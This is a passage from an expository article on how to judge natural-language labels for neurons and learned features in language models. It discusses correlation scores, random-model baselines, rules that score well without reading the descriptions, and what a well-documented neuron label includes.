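Correlation passed only when the researchers drew the test inputs at random. When half the inputs were top examples, as in the original GPT-4 method, doubling the label's coverage lowered the score for only about 60% of the neurons. With so many top examples, the test resembles recall. This explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring descriptions.

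The researchers also tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88 on random inputs and 0.66 on the mixture with top examples.

Both of PRISM's scores fail the missing labels test. They compare a neuron's activations on texts written to fit a description with its activations on other texts. If a neuron responds to all cats, texts about black cats will activate it, so the description "black cats" will pass even though it leaves out other cats. The test that Avrahamy and colleagues used has the same weakness. It can show that a description is partly right but not that it is complete.

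Random samples must be large for rare neurons, since this neuron is active on only about 100 of every 100,000 tokens. A more efficient method is to measure the hit rate on active tokens and the false alarm rate on inactive ones, then combine them using the neuron's real frequency, as in the table of a million tokens. The inactive sample still has to be large, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only about one error in 1,000 tokens.

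### Random models and scores without labels

A score of 0.8 means little unless we know what a meaningless label, or a label for a feature of a model with random weights, would score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights. They then had a language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

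In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

Labels for a random model's features can be correct. A random network still gives the token "cat" a consistent vector, and an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to it. "The word 'cat'" is a correct input-side label for that direction, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Counting the tokens a feature responded to distinguished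 random from trained models better than the scores did.

This result is about learned features, but neurons need the same comparison. Ye and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons from an untrained model scored not far below descriptions of trained neurons.

Another kind of baseline ignores the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well simple rules could do using only the way the test items were put together. In one test, from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of many learned features, a language model reads a description and judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit it. The software that generated the items marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared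 with 84% for the language models that read the descriptions. A version of the rule that wasn't given this number reached 90% on 500 new features.

Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's data for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The files list the five top excerpts before the random ones. A rule that predicted activations from this order alone had an average correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

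If a rule that ignores the description can get the same score, the score alone is no evidence for the description. This doesn't show that the language models used such shortcuts. Chen found no sign that two of them followed the number of marks, and didn't find that published rankings of features were wrong.

Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best such rule and checking that shuffled descriptions do no better than the rule. In one test, Chen cut excerpts at random positions so that the strongest token's position gave no clue. Across 49 features, predictions from the correct descriptions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. Because the shuffled descriptions scored near zero, 0.33 is better evidence for the correct ones than 0.8 would be without the comparison.

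### What a defensible label includes

A label is easier to check, and harder to misuse, if it comes with the conditions under which someone tested it. Balogh's neuron 2123 is a good example because the paper gives most of them:

| Part of the label | Neuron 2123, last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Input side | active on word fragments; complete content words lower its activation |
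| Output side | makes "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma more likely |
| Sign | positive activations |
| Activation range | above 1.0, which covers 11.3% of tokens |
| Text | 512,000 tokens of English Wikipedia |
| Score against a baseline | none for this description |
| Effect of an intervention | setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better.)

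The much shorter label "detects word fragments" would leave out that the neuron is also weakly active on most other tokens and that the model hardly needs it. Four other neurons are almost always active with it and promote similar words. Setting all five to zero raises perplexity by only 0.2% on average, but by 2.4% on the tokens where Balogh finds the layer helps most. An average effect can therefore depend on the choice of text as much as a label does.

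One way to supply the missing score could be to take random tokens from the same text, use only the description to flag those where the activation should exceed 1.0, and count how many flags are right. Flagging tokens at random would be right 11.3% of the time. Flagging every token that continues a word might do much better, so the full description should have to beat that rule too.
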